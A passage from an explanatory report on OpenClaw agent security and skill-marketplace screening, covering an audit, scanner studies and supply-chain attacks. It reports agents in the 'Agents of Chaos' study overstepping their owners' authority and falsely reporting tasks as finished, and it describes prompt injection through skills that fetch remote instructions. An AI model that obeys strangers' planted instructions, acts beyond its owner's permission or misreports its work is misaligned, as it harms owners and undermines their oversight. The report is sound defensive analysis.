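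ClawBeat reports that the maintainers fixed all "actionable" issues in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. It doesn't define "actionable", explain why there were 27 private advisories for 24 vulnerabilities, or mention a retest.

OpenAI backed the audit, employs OpenClaw's founder and donates to the project's foundation. These ties are a reason to read the full report, but hardly a reason to dismiss it, since Trail of Bits has its own reputation to protect and 24 published flaws don't look like a whitewash. But the number means little without knowing how long the auditors spent and which parts of the code they covered. The maintainers had earlier planned a review of the entire OpenClaw codebase and ecosystem, and deployers should check how much of that the auditors reached.

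### Is there a long-term version?

OpenClaw has a slower release line, extended-stable, which its maintainers don't yet call long-term support. In *On the Road to LTS*, they promise to support each version for at least a month and until the next one arrives. The first version, 2026.6.33, is an existing June release with security and reliability fixes from later releases.

Each line ends when the main project moves into a new month, so a company that wants continuous fixes must accept a month's worth of new features about 12 times a year. Other users have a few weeks to find problems in those features first. The line also excludes the phone and desktop apps.

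The audit offers some evidence that the arrangement works, because version 2026.7.33 belongs to this slower line and received the fixes. A stronger test will be whether severe fixes keep reaching this line at the same time as the main line.

The maintainers announced a public "maturity scorecard" alongside extended-stable. It grades 50 parts of the product on quality and completeness, using test results, open bug reports and human judgement. The scorecard can help deployers avoid unfinished features, but a high grade isn't evidence of security, because a complete, popular and well-tested feature can still give an agent far too much access.

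### The dispute over "Agents of Chaos"

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known test of OpenClaw. Over two weeks in February 2026, 20 invited AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents and tried to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory that lasted between conversations, and access to a Discord server where people other than its owner could give it instructions.

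The team reports at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed strangers, revealed private information, accepted an impostor as their owner, and ran up uncontrolled costs. Some reported tasks as finished when they were not.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret. The agent agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting email. It eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, and asked the researcher for permission rather than its owner. She approved twice, and the reset left the agent without access to its own mail.

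Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which agents resisted, including one where an agent refused to help fake an email and another where an agent rejected an attempt at manipulation.

Steinberger objects that the team gave the agents administrator rights, disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. The first version of the paper disclosed most of this setup, including unrestricted command-line access, administrator rights in some cases and no limits on tools, but called these "project-specific choices" without explaining how they differed from the defaults. A later version explains the differences and adds that the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people talk to an agent.

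The objection is strongest on the amount of damage, because an agent with fewer tools and no administrator rights could not have done everything that these agents did. The study also can't show how often an ordinary installation would fail. It was designed only to establish that such failures could happen.

The complaint about the missing sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw's policy lists a disabled sandbox as the expected default. The researchers' agents were close to what a new user gets in that respect. They may even have been safer for their owners, since each ran on a separate virtual machine and could not reach anyone's personal files.

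Several findings don't depend on the disabled guardrails. An agent doesn't need administrator rights to believe an impostor, forward a private email or report work it hasn't done. Keeping strangers off Discord would have stopped many of the attacks, but strangers can also email any agent that reads its owner's inbox. In the Varonis phishing tests, an OpenClaw agent emailed passwords to an outsider, which points to the same weakness.

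Steinberger advises giving each agent one trusted user and separating agents and credentials at each trust boundary. This advice is sound, but it became harder to follow once OpenClaw added sharing as a feature.

### What version 2.0 left open

OpenClaw 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, came out in August 2026 and closed one serious gap. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the installer now stops before making any changes if a network setup would expose OpenClaw without a login. This should reduce the number of new gateways open to anyone who finds them, but it does nothing for old ones whose owners never update.

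Deployers still have to choose whether to use the sandbox. One setting runs commands in the sandbox if one is running, and on the host if not. A deployer who checks only that setting could believe that the agent is contained when it isn't.

The maintainers have a practical reason for loose defaults. They told GitHub that users complained when OpenClaw tightened limits on which folders an agent could reach. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, has pointed out that OpenClaw's built-in security controls are limited and advises users to be ready to add their own.

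Stored secrets are another weak point. Steinberger says the project has moved towards references, which let a setting point to a password or key without containing it. This keeps credentials out of prompts, logs and transcripts, but doesn't by itself encrypt them where they are stored. Version 2.0 also keeps an unencrypted snapshot of recent conversation in the user's browser profile to make startup faster, and this can include passwords that people paste into chats. Unless their own tests show otherwise, deployers should assume that anyone with access to the computer account running OpenClaw can read whatever the gateway can read.

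Shared sessions are the most awkward addition. An owner can let colleagues read a conversation, suggest changes or take part directly. Pogorelec reports that, according to the documentation, these controls are not a security boundary. They can prevent honest mistakes, such as a colleague typing into the wrong conversation, but can't reliably keep an employee out of a manager's private files. In February, the maintainers could fairly say that the researchers had shared their agents against advice. Since August, sharing an agent within a team has been an intended use, but the team's members still need to trust each other with everything the agent can reach.

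Upgrading to version 2.0 also makes it harder to return to an earlier release, because it moves conversations into a database that older versions can't read. Deployers who go back have to restore the old files first, and won't see any conversations created since the upgrade. Because they may need to leave a bad release quickly, a verified backup is part of the security plan.

OpenClaw kept moving in the same direction after the September audit. Its October release, *v2026.10.1*, added full backups, a way to find installed skills, and support for apps delivered through MCP. By November 25, the project had also announced on its blog OpenClaw Enterprise, for managing agents in "sensitive environments", and Multiplayer, for teams. Anyone considering these products would benefit from asking what outside testing they have had and reading the advisories published since the audit.

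### The scoring sheet, filled in

These marks come from applying the scoring sheet to the evidence up to early December 2026. The marking is deliberately strict, so a statement by the project counts as "claimed" until someone outside the project confirms it.

| Evidence | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | Retested | AISLE, Lusk and Cyera all reported flaws that the maintainers fixed |
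| Threat model | Claimed | It is detailed, but outsiders can't compare it with most rejected reports |
| Long-term version | Claimed | The maintainers say the audit fixes reached the slower line, which changes monthly |
| Incident reports | Claimed | The maintainers explained two troubled April releases, but the check needs an outside account |
| Time to fix | Verified | Lusk describes fixes within hours, and Cyera's four flaws were fixed in the month it reported them |
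| Signed releases with provenance | Claimed | The release policy requires signatures, and deployers can check recent releases themselves |
| Independent audit | Claimed | The summary gives counts and causes, but the check needs the full report |
| Safe defaults | Absent | The sandbox is off, although the installer now blocks network setups without a login |
| Outside attack tests | Verified | Shapira and colleagues published their method and chat logs |

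The mark for attack tests reflects the quality of the evidence. The results themselves were poor, and they came from an early version with unusual settings. Repeating the attacks on a current version, with both the default and the recommended settings, would show how much of the problem the maintainers have fixed and how much they have left to deployers.

Some of OpenClaw's marks would be easy to raise. A deployer can check the provenance of recent releases in an afternoon and get the full audit report. The sandbox takes more work, because deployers have to switch it on and test it before they give the agent any real accounts.

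## Can marketplaces screen out malicious plugins?

Marketplaces can block much of the malware that scanners recognise, but they can't screen out every malicious plugin. Screening is difficult because malicious plugins are rare, many legitimate ones do things that look dangerous, and some harmful ones contain no malware. The best evidence comes from ClawHub, whose operators have published their screening method and its results for 67,453 skills.

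### How ClawHub screens a skill

ClawHub added automated screening after the ClawHavoc campaign and expanded it in June 2026. According to OpenClaw, three scanners now examine each new version of a skill, and a language model weighs their results before the version enters the catalogue.

One scanner uses static rules to search a skill's files for risky patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords or installs software from an untrusted source. It doesn't run the code, and it can't check whether a risky action suits the skill's purpose.

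VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, scans the bundled files with about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known malicious ones. It is best at recognising known malware. In February 2026, it also began using Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to read whole OpenClaw skills and summarise what they do, regardless of their descriptions (VirusTotal, 2026).

NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to check a skill for hidden instructions, excessive access, and behaviour that differs from its stated purpose. Its method builds on the vulnerability study by Liu and colleagues, so it flags risky features as well as signs of malice.

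The language model that weighs these results is part of a system called ClawScan, and it also receives information about the skill's origin and earlier moderation decisions. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that many useful tools need passwords or run commands, so ClawScan checks whether a skill's powers are disclosed and fit its purpose. Publishers can add a note to explain unusual behaviour, but OpenClaw treats it as context rather than proof, which is sensible because a malicious publisher can write one too.

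ClawScan's verdict is "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious". A malicious verdict blocks downloads of that version. A suspicious skill normally stays available with a warning. No scanner's finding alone blocks a skill. In severe cases, ClawHub can also put a listing or a publisher on hold, which hides the affected skills until someone reviews them. Users see a separate risk level for how much power a skill has when used as intended, so a legitimate skill that posts from a user's account can still be rated medium risk.

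OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lets publishers download the scan results for a blocked version, fix the problem and upload the skill under a new version number. Staff can lift a hold after confirming a false alarm, and people with banned accounts can appeal through a form. An earlier version, from May, also let publishers request a new scan. The instructions for ClawHub's staff, copied in Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, let moderators restore a hidden skill by hand if they record a reason. These rules set no deadline for a decision. Sharing scan results is fair to honest publishers, but it also gives attackers some idea of what to change.

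### What do 67,453 scan results show?

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared the three scanners on the latest public version of each skill as of May 31, 2026. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own organisations' tools.

The three scanners mostly flagged different skills, though the researchers had expected them to flag many of the same ones. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the whole collection.

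For any pair of scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either one were flagged by both. The overlap was highest between SkillSpector and the static rules, which both flagged 3,511 of the 33,779 skills that at least one of them flagged.

The low overlap between SkillSpector and the static rules makes their disagreement look larger than it is, because SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that the static rules did, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. It actually flagged 79% of those skills, compared with 49% of all skills. VirusTotal and the static rules flagged similar numbers of skills, so their 6.5% overlap is better evidence that two scanners were finding different things.

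| Scanner | All 67,453 skills | 25,504 with a suspicious verdict | 206 with a malicious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 3,228 (12.7%) | 150 (72.8%) |
| Static rules | 4,434 (6.6%) | 3,053 (12.0%) | 26 (12.6%) |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 19,209 (75.3%) | 14 (6.8%) |
| No scanner | 31,853 (47.2%) | 5,333 (20.9%) | 50 (24.3%) |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners specialise. VirusTotal recognises malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector finds excessive or undisclosed powers. ClawScan labelled as malicious 50 skills that no scanner had flagged, based on evidence such as their origin and moderation history.

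No simple rule for combining the scanners would work well. If ClawHub blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would remove more than half its catalogue and still let through those 50 skills. If it blocked only the skills that all three flagged, it would block at most 468 and miss most of the skills that received a malicious verdict.

### Why disagreement doesn't show which scanner is right

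If VirusTotal flags a skill and the other two scanners don't, VirusTotal may have recognised malware that the others don't look for, or it may have raised a false alarm. The skill counts as a disagreement in both cases. Agreement between scanners doesn't prove that their verdict is correct, because two scanners can make the same mistake.

ClawScan's verdicts can't be used to judge the scanners' accuracy, because its model received the scanners' results as input. If the model tends to follow VirusTotal, the two will agree that a skill is malicious even when both are wrong. SkillSpector and ClawScan also both use language models, which may miss the same malicious skills. Koc and colleagues acknowledge these problems and propose having people label a sample of the disputed skills. To measure how much the scanners miss, people would also need to check a random sample of the skills that nothing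 flagged.

SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills but only 6.8% of the 206 with malicious verdicts, which shows how misleading such comparisons can be. As a detection rate, 6.8% would be far worse than flagging the same share of skills at random. Koc and colleagues suggest that the evidence against these 206 skills lay mostly in bundled code or in their origin. Missing results may also have lowered the figure, because SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills in the collection and the study counts a missing result as "not flagged".

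The verdicts also cover more than attacks on users. ClawScan rated a browser-automation skill malicious because it promoted ways around websites' bot detection, which might not harm the person installing it. It gave a suspicious verdict to a TV remote-control skill from a known OpenClaw maintainer because the skill could accept commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose. ClawHub has reasons to act on both, but neither verdict means the publisher was trying to steal anything.

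### How many flags are false alarms?

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills look more dangerous when scanners read them without the rest of the project. They collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three catalogues: ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. Different scanners had flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of the skills they examined. Five scanners had examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and only 33 failed all five.

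A scanner's flag rate can also change quickly. VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had results for in this study's data from around March, but only 8.0% in the May data from Koc and colleagues. The reason is unclear, but such a large drop suggests that flag rates depend heavily on how a scanner is set up or which skills it has scanned.

For the main test, Holzbauer and colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 skills that had failed both a scanner from the networking company Cisco and their own scanner based on GPT-5.3. They could download the surrounding project for 2,887 of them. A language model then read part of each project's documentation and code and judged whether the skill fitted the project. Only 15 skills (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The analysis cost about $24, so a marketplace could afford to repeat it regularly.

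This is good evidence that many flags were false alarms, but it doesn't prove that the other 99.48% were. The model read at most three code files from each project, and at most 100 lines of each file. An attacker can also build a project that makes a malicious skill look normal. Two researchers independently checked 18 of the projects and judged them all harmless, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with as many as 15% of the flagged projects being malicious. The test also excluded ClawHub, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project to compare them with.

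A small company's test of its own tools supports the same conclusion. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings that it rated high or critical. None was malicious, and 269 were false alarms, including warnings about security skills that quoted the attacks they were meant to prevent. SkillSpector also blocked nine of the ten malicious skills they wrote to test it. Those attacks may have been easier to spot than a real attacker's, but the result suggests that a scanner with many false alarms can still be useful.

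### Analysing instructions and code together

Some attacks are hard to recognise from the instructions or the code alone. In the malicious presentation skill described earlier, an instruction to make a backup and a script that uploads a file could each look harmless unless a reviewer considered them together.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, built a scanner that connects a skill's written instructions to its code. A language model first translates the instructions into simple program-like statements. For example, an instruction to read a key and upload it becomes one statement that reads a file and another that sends its contents over the network. The scanner links these statements to the code in a map of how data moves. It then tracks where each piece of data came from, how sensitive it is and what it could do, and applies fixed rules to find dangerous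 paths. The language model also helps judge some ambiguous instructions, but most of the security decision doesn't depend on its output.

Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner and seven others on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. For each scanner that uses a language model, they repeated the test with five models. These are the averages for their scanner and three popular open-source ones. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

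| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' scanner | 95.2% | 24% | 80.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.3% | 18% | 82.0% |
| SkillSpector | 88.2% | 51% | 63.3% |
| Cisco's Skill-Scanner | 89.7% | 53% | 62.8% |

SkillSpector's detection rate of 88.2% is another reason not to treat the 6.8% from ClawHub as a measure of its ability. The figures in the last column would be much worse in a real marketplace, because half the skills in this test were malicious.

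Zhao and colleagues then ran their scanner on 66,157 skills that were on ClawHub on April 20, 2026. It flagged 2,473. They ran each flagged skill, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter of those flagged. The scanner wrongly flagged about 2.8% of the skills not confirmed as malicious, a far lower rate than in the benchmark, where the harmless skills were probably harder to judge.

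Two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. Without them, 75 of the scanner's 1,921 flags would have been correct, or about one in 26. The researchers didn't review the skills the scanner passed, so nobody knows how many malicious ones it missed.

By July 15, only 23 of the 627 skills could still be identified on ClawHub, and all of them carried a malicious or suspicious label. Removing skills after publication therefore seems to work for attacks that someone has found, but it doesn't help people who had already installed the skills.

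### Why most flags can be wrong even with a good scanner

A hypothetical marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 330 are malicious. Its scanner detects 80% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The assumed share of malicious skills is close to the share that ESET blocked, and the scanner's two rates are round figures chosen for illustration.

The scanner catches 264 malicious skills (80% of 330) and misses 66. It also flags about 4,984 harmless ones (5% of 99,670), so only about one in twenty of its 5,248 flags is correct. At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 875 hours to check them all.

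| Situation | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 264 | 66 | 4,984 | 5% |
| Detection rises to 95% | 314 | 16 | 4,984 | 6% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 264 | 66 | 997 | 21% |
| 11.9% of skills are malicious | 9,520 | 2,380 | 4,405 | 68% |

Better detection catches more attacks but barely changes how much reviewers can trust a flag. Reducing false alarms increases that trust much more. The last row uses the share of malicious skills that Koi Security found during the ClawHavoc campaign. The same scanner would seem far more accurate during such a campaign than in an ordinary month, so there is reason to distrust accuracy figures reported without the number of tested skills that were malicious.

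Scanning still reduces the risk of installing a malicious skill. In the original example, about one skill in 300 is malicious before scanning, compared with one in 1,400 among those that pass, so the scan would cut the risk almost fivefold for a deployer choosing skills at random. It would help much less against an attacker who designed a skill to get past that particular scanner.

### What scanning misses

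Unit 42 looked for malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five that the marketplace had not blocked. Two were the skills with fake prerequisites described earlier. One had passed ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict, even though the trick was already well known from ClawHavoc.

Another skill delivered the Mac password stealer from ClawHavoc. Its publisher had put the malware in a file that many scanners would skip. VirusTotal rated the skill clean, and people could still download it in mid-May, two months after another security company had publicly identified it. A marketplace can prevent this kind of failure by withholding approval from any skill that contains a file it couldn't scan.

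The remaining two were financial schemes that needed no malware. One posed as a neutral adviser on banks and investment services. It told the agent to recommend about 60 products with links that earned the publisher a commission. It fetched the product list from the publisher's website on each use, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. The operator could buy tokens cheaply first, then sell them to people who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

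An antivirus engine would find little to flag in either scheme. A scanner would have to detect that the supposedly neutral adviser had a financial interest, or that an investment plan was unfair to the people paying for it. These are judgements about honesty, and people can disagree about when an undisclosed commission becomes malicious.

OpenClaw removed all five malicious skills after Unit 42 reported them. Nobody knows how many other malicious skills were on ClawHub at the time, so these five cases can't show how often its screening misses them. Unit 42's search also ended before ClawHub added SkillSpector, so it doesn't show whether the current process would catch the five skills.

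Human reviewers can also miss malicious instructions. After analyzing 35,878 skills, VirusTotal reported in October that some malicious ones hide instructions from reviewers (*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, 2026). A formatted web page may not show everything in the file that the agent will read, so reviewers should look at the raw text.

Skills that are harmless alone can also cause harm together. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found pairs of public skills that each passed a security check but together let an agent carry out a malicious task. The attacker in their study chose the skills and wrote the agent's request, so the study doesn't measure how often people install such pairs by accident. A marketplace can't realistically test every pair, because 67,453 skills can form almost 2.3 billion of them. It also doesn't know what other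 tools each user has, but a deployer does.

### What do other stores promise?

Stores differ in who can add a skill, what they check and whether a failed check blocks a skill. The entries for Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory come from descriptions by Holzbauer and colleagues in early 2026, and the others come from the operators' own documentation.

| Store or service | Who can add a skill | What it checks | What happens after a bad result |
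|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone with an established GitHub account | Static rules, VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawScan | It blocks malicious versions and labels others |
| Skills.sh | Anyone, without logging in | Several outside companies' scanners | It shows the result to users |
| SkillsDirectory | Anyone with a GitHub account, subject to moderation | More than 50 fixed rules | It shows the result to users |
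| Anthropic's scanning for Enterprise customers | Members of the customer's organisation | Claude reads the skill or plugin | It blocks a failed version unless an authorised person allows it |

Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly direct users to files on GitHub, while ClawHub distributes its own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose GitHub addresses a stranger could have taken over because the owners had abandoned their account names. A marketplace that scans a skill and later sends users to a copy hosted by someone else can't guarantee that they download the version it scanned.

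Anthropic provides scanning only to customers on its Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude checks third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail". Most scans take one or two minutes. An authorised person can override a failure, but only for that version.

The scan has large gaps. It doesn't cover MCP servers or skills that were already in the organisation when scanning began. It also excludes organisations that manage their own encryption keys, require Anthropic to keep none of their data, or use settings for US health-privacy law, although these customers may have the most sensitive data. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* says that skills uploaded through the API aren't scanned, and tells customers to use its review checklist as well. Anthropic warns that passing the scan "isn't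 a guarantee" of safety.

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving its Team plan, sold to groups of 2 to 150 people, out of the malware check. Enterprise customers must buy at least 20 seats, so a company with ten employees would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. Small companies are also the least likely to have someone who can review a skill properly. Anthropic's automatic checks cover its own directory, so they don't help a small team with a skill from elsewhere.

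For comparison, Novaknown points to Microsoft's marketplace for the code editor VS Code. Microsoft scans and signs every extension, blocks malicious ones, and then removes them from users' computers, all free of charge. Automatic removal is particularly useful because it helps people who installed an extension before anyone knew it was malicious.

### Open publication or a curated catalogue?

An open marketplace lets anyone publish and warns users about possible dangers. A curated catalogue lists only plugins that someone has approved.

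Open publication gives people more choice and lets authors release fixes without waiting for a reviewer. Strict blocking would also reject work from many honest publishers, as the 4,984 false alarms in the example show. People who can't find a skill in a strict marketplace may install it from a source with no screening instead. Holzbauer and colleagues found 91,583 skills on GitHub that they had not collected from any of the three catalogues.

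But this approach relies on users paying attention to warnings, and ClawScan rated 37.8% of the skills on ClawHub suspicious. People who see warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them, especially if the skills they install seem to work. Warnings about unusual powers would be more useful if marketplaces kept them visibly separate from evidence of malice, as ClawHub tries to do with its risk levels.

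A curated catalogue gives users fewer decisions to make, but someone has to review the plugins and can miss a well-hidden attack. A slow review can also delay a security fix. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* describes a form of curation for organisations. A reviewer can approve each skill before colleagues see it, and everyone stays on the approved version until the reviewer accepts an update.

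Open publication with warnings is reasonable for people experimenting on a computer with nothing valuable on it. An organisation that gives agents access to customer data or company accounts is better off with its own short catalogue, even if it finds the plugins in an open marketplace. The same imperfect scanners are much more useful for a short catalogue, because someone can investigate every alarm. If the organisation wanted 50 plugins, the scanner in the example would raise only two or three false alarms.

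## How should a deployer vet a plugin and keep the approved version fixed?

An organisation with a short internal catalogue still has to decide which plugins to include and make sure employees get the versions it reviewed. A sensible review has eight steps: stating the need, identifying the publisher, listing what the plugin can reach, reading its instructions and code, checking for content it fetches while running, testing it with fake credentials, approving one exact version, and setting a date for the next review. The quickest steps come first because the reviewer may reject the plugin at any of them. No study appears to have measured how many malicious plugins such a review catches, but each step responds to attacks that researchers have documented.

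Suppose an accounting firm with 30 employees wants its agents to find meeting times, and someone suggests Slotfinder, a skill from a small company called Fernhill Tools (both are invented). The skill contains a SKILL.md file, a script that reads the user's calendar, and a link to a page of scheduling rules on Fernhill's website.

### Before opening the files

The firm writes down that it needs to find times when up to five colleagues are free. The agent doesn't have to know what anyone's meetings are about or send invitations. The reviewer can later compare this note with what the plugin can do. The firm may also find that it needs no plugin, because its calendar service can already find these times.

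The reviewer then identifies the publisher, starting from the company's own website because a marketplace listing is easy to fake. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, and these appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. Slotfinder passes this check because Fernhill's website links to the same repository as the listing, but the check would not detect an attacker who had taken over Fernhill's account.

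The list of what a plugin can reach depends more on the platform than on the plugin's description. In Claude Code, Slotfinder's script could open any file the employee can open. The list should also include accounts, network addresses, hooks and any other software the plugin brings in. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* warns that a marketplace skill can influence which outside code an agent installs, so a skill that ships without outside code may still lead the agent to install some.

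A calendar also contains text from strangers, because anyone who can send an invitation can write its title. Full calendar access would therefore expose the agent to prompt injection. Many calendar services can share only the times when someone is busy, which is all the firm needs.

### Reading the files

The reviewer reads the files as raw text in a plain editor, because opening them in a coding agent could be dangerous. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Some of the flaws had no patch when the article came out.

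Reviewing only a plugin's SKILL.md files is not enough. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign in which the main skill files covered ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in a setup guide that the agent would open only when it had to install or start the program. Several skills sent the agent to another skill, which led to the guide, so a reviewer could read one of them in full and find nothing wrong.

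The reviewer also needs to read the package that employees will actually install. The same attacker published a Python package from a repository with harmless-looking source code, but the repository's automated workflow ignored that code and published a file the attacker had uploaded by hand.

Slotfinder's 70-line script requests the title and description of every event in the next month but uses only the start and end times. This looks careless rather than hostile, and a calendar key limited to busy times would make it harmless.

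Next, the reviewer looks for anything the plugin fetches while running. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest checking for downloaded scripts, code imported from web addresses, settings fetched from remote servers, and instruction or memory files loaded from untrusted repositories. The reviewer also looks for commands that install the latest version of any software, because the latest version will change.

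SKILL.md includes an instruction for the agent to read Fernhill's rules page before every search. The page currently has a list of public holidays and a preference for morning meetings, but Fernhill or anyone who breaks into its website could add an instruction at any time. The reviewer therefore copies the rules into a local file and deletes the link.

### A trial with nothing to steal

The reviewer runs the edited plugin on a disposable virtual machine with a fake calendar and fake keys. If the plugin reads one of the keys or contacts an unexpected address, the reviewer ends the review.

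The reviewer should log activity as it happens, since a search for leftover files afterwards could miss an attack. One part of the malware that Zenity found ran only once in each project folder and deleted its downloaded program after a minute. The trial should also include a fresh installation, a missing component and a restart. A trial that shows nothing suspicious is only limited evidence of safety, because malware can stay inactive until a date or task that the reviewer didn't try.

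### The approval record

The reviewer approves Slotfinder with conditions and writes them down.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Need | Find times when up to five colleagues are free |
| Publisher | Fernhill Tools; its website links to the repository |
| Original version | 1.4.2, with the full hash of the commit |
| Changes | Replaced the remote rules page with a local file |
| Approved version | The firm's edited copy, with a hash of its contents |
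| Access allowed | Busy times, through the calendar service only |
| Access refused | Event titles, invitations, email and client files |
| Trial | December 1, 2026; two hours; no unexpected connections |
| Not tested | Behaviour over several days |
| Responsible person | The office's IT manager |
| Next review | March 1, 2027, or sooner after an update, a security report or a change of owner |
| Removal | Withdraw it from the catalogue, delete installed copies and cancel the calendar key |

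The record needs two hashes because editing a file changes its hash. Because of the edit, the firm must now copy Fernhill's future fixes into its own version. The three-month interval is a judgement, and a plugin with more access would need a shorter one.

### Why approval doesn't cover what runs later

A skill called brand-landingpage shows why the reviewer removed the link. The security company AIR made it as a test and published the results in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill's stated purpose was to build web pages with Google's Stitch design tool. AIR submitted it to a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and the maintainers accepted it within days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

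The skill contained instructions for the agent to install software by following the documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first, the address led to the real Stitch documentation. Once people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

Public scan results support AIR's statement that scanners passed the skill. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) rated the skill "safe" on April 23 and treated AIR's address as the vendor's own. A second Gen Agent Trust Hub scan on May 2 gave the same rating. Tessl's *brand-landingpage* shows a pass from Snyk with no findings.

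A similar skill on ClawHub, with no known link to AIR, got a worse result. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) rates it "suspicious" because it might install packages or ask for a key that its listing didn't mention. Comparing a skill's instructions with its declared needs can therefore expose such weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

Zenity's case was a real attack. On July 2, someone created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's whole repository. By July 5, the copied skills were listed in the skills.sh catalogue and still matched the originals. On July 11, the attacker added a harmful setup guide in seven places. The guide told agents to run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys.

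Six of the skills already had 46,600 installs between them that day. Zenity noticed them on August 1 and reported them. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours. A reviewer who read the skills on July 5 would have found no harmful instructions, but the publisher check could have stopped the skills because the organisation was three days old and didn't belong to Paperclip's makers.

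Both companies had something to promote. AIR was about to launch a marketplace, and Zenity (2026) announced its findings together with AI Total, a free service that runs skills in a contained environment. Only some of their claims have outside support.

| Claim | Support from outside the company |
|---|---|
| AIR's skill passed scanners | Published results from two scanning services |
| Scanners miss changes behind a link | The Hacker News says others have demonstrated this independently |
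| AIR's skill reached 26,000 agents, some on company accounts | None |
| AIR could have taken full control of those agents | None, and its script only collected email addresses |
| Zenity's attacker spread password-stealing code | Amazon Inspector and another researcher reported the attacker's Python packages |
| The skills had over 1.7 million installs | The figure comes from the counters on skills.sh |
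| The number of people harmed | Nobody knows |

The 1.7 million figure adds up installs across many related skills, so one person could count several times. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, overstates what these numbers show. The article does note that after a marketplace deletes a listing, users must remove installed copies themselves. Even that may not be enough, because Unit 42 found earlier skills that set up a scheduled task on the computer, which kept running after the user deleted the skill.

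### What a pin covers

A hash is a short string calculated from the contents of a file or folder. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a hash identifies one exact version. A version number is less reliable because a publisher may be able to put new files under an old number. Git, which most of these plugins use, gives each saved snapshot, or commit, a 40-character hash.

A marketplace entry can include that hash, and the platform should then install only that snapshot, even if the publisher adds changes later. Many entries are not pinned this way, and Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling an unpinned Claude Code plugin installs whatever is in its main branch at that moment.

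Pinning the copied Paperclip skills on July 5 would have kept out the harmful setup guide. Pinning would not have stopped AIR's skill, because the attack didn't require any change to the skill's own files. Unit 42 found real attackers using the same method. Their skills linked to text-sharing sites, where the attackers could replace the malware without editing the published skill.

Pins also can't stop the code on a remote MCP server from changing, because it runs on someone else's computer. Molecule AI, a small platform vendor, plans to store a hash of each tool's name, description and inputs, and to refuse a connection if the hash changes. This would detect a rewritten description but miss new behaviour behind an unchanged one, such as an email tool that starts sending hidden copies.

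### Plugin4Shell

A pin also works only if the platform checks it. On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never confirmed that they had received it.

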